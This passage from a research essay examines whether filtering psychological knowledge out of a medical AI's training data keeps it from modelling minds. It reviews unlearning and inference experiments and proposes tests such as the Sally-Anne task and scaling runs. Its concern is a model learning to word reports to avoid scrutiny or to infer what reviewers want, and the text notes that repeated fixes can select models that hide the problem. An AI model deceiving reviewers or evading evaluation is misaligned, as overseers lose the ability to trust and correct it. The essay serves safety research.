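That figure depends on doing the extra training with the new experts still attached and deleting them afterwards. When the team trained the stripped model directly, as anyone who downloaded it would, its score rose to 63.0%. Builders who kept a medical AI to themselves could do the extra training before deleting the experts. The higher score is still a good reason not to start with a general model and hope to remove the psychology later.

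Models take longer to learn a subject they were never taught than to relearn one they were trained to forget. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring their masked model back to normal, compared with 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method. The models trained on data with the biology filtered out needed 85–92 million, so masking had little advantage over filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the strictest token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU.

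### Working out what was removed

Filtering may also fail if a model works out the missing knowledge from hints. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave existing language models further training on the distances between an unnamed place, "City 50337", and various known cities. No document identified the city, but the models could identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models given further training only on the results of coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

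Later work has made the effect look more troubling but also simpler to explain. In late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a love of Wagner, and the model took on his persona. Earlier that year, Atticus Wang and colleagues had found that many results of this general kind occur because the extra training adds much the same push towards one concept to everything the model does.

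The models had learned about Paris and Hitler before the experiment, so they only had to make the connection. A medical AI trained from scratch on translated facts would have no existing concept of belief or fear to connect those facts to, so it would have to form one.

A system trained on medical data would have reason to learn some psychology. In antidepressant trials, patients improve considerably on placebos. In the VOICE trial of HIV prevention, many women reported taking tablets, but blood tests did not detect the drug. A system that predicts trial results has to allow for both effects. It could simply subtract them as corrections, but it would predict better if it learned that the placebo effect tends to be larger for injections than for pills, and larger when patients have better odds of getting the real drug. A single hidden variable, essentially the patient's expectation, would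 account for much of this. The system would still be far from knowing how to word a report to keep readers from checking the appendix.

The filtering experiments are mildly reassuring. Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all of their biology but did not infer enough medicine from it to beat guessing on exams. But these models were small, and MIRI's warning is about strong ones. The filtered models could also still tell medical text from other text almost as well as ordinary models could, so they could roughly locate the gap in their knowledge. This was useful because it made the models filtered with placeholders easier to train to refuse medical questions. However, a medical AI might also learn to recognise where psychology was missing, such as after the words "the patient stopped treatment because".

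### An experiment on bodies and minds

None of these four projects tried to keep physiology and remove psychology. Researchers could test that split with much the same tools, by training several versions of one model, all of the same size and with the same amount of text:

- one on ordinary medical papers
- one on the same papers with the psychological tokens removed
- one on the papers with an equal number of random tokens removed
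- one on a complete translation into a special-purpose language
- one on a translation without the psychological statements

The random deletions would show how much of any loss comes just from gaps in the training text. Comparing the two translations would separate the effect of leaving out psychology from the effect of leaving out English. With enough money, the researchers could repeat the whole experiment for each of the four ways of dividing bodily from psychological knowledge.

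The researchers could use Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments used to train Centaur, to test how well each model predicts people's choices. Its games consist mostly of options and rewards, so they would be fairly easy to translate for the models that had never seen English. The researchers should test each model as it is and again after a small, fixed amount of practice on other people's choices, because a model that starts badly but catches up after a few hundred examples would not be reassuring.

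Psychologists have a standard test for reasoning about beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look when she comes back. A model might fail only because it can't follow the story, so it should also get a version that doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. In that version, a camera photographs the marble in the basket, Anne moves the marble, and the model must say where the marble is in the photograph. A model that answers correctly about the photograph but not about Sally lacks the kind of knowledge its builders meant to remove.

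A third test would be closer to an audit. The researchers would collect pairs of scientific reports on equally sound work, where reviewers had approved only one of each pair, and see whether the model could identify the approved one.

Medical exams would then measure how much medical knowledge the model loses when psychological knowledge is filtered out. Questions about psychiatry should be scored separately from questions about hearts and kidneys, since everyone expects to lose some psychiatry. Expressing all the results as slowdowns, as Rathi and Radford do, would make them comparable. If a filter made reasoning about beliefs take 1,000 times as much compute to learn and cardiology only 1.2 times as much, most builders of a domain-restricted AI would accept the tradeoff. If the figures were 10 and 5, the filter would have done serious damage to the model's medical knowledge for very little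 gain in safety.

The researchers should repeat these experiments with models of several sizes. If a strong learner can infer how minds work from medical text, the filtered models should start to catch up with the unfiltered ones as they grow, and builders could use the size at which that begins as a rough limit. The smallest models would probably fail the story about Sally even without a filter, so the researchers could instead measure how well each of them predicts ordinary writing about people.

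Developers should hold back some of the tests until the filter is final. MIRI complains that AI developers respond to a warning sign by trying one fix after another until the sign disappears, which favours systems that hide the problem over systems that don't have it. A team that kept adjusting its filter until the model failed the Sally test could easily end up with a model that does badly on stories like Sally's but is still good at working out what its reviewers think.
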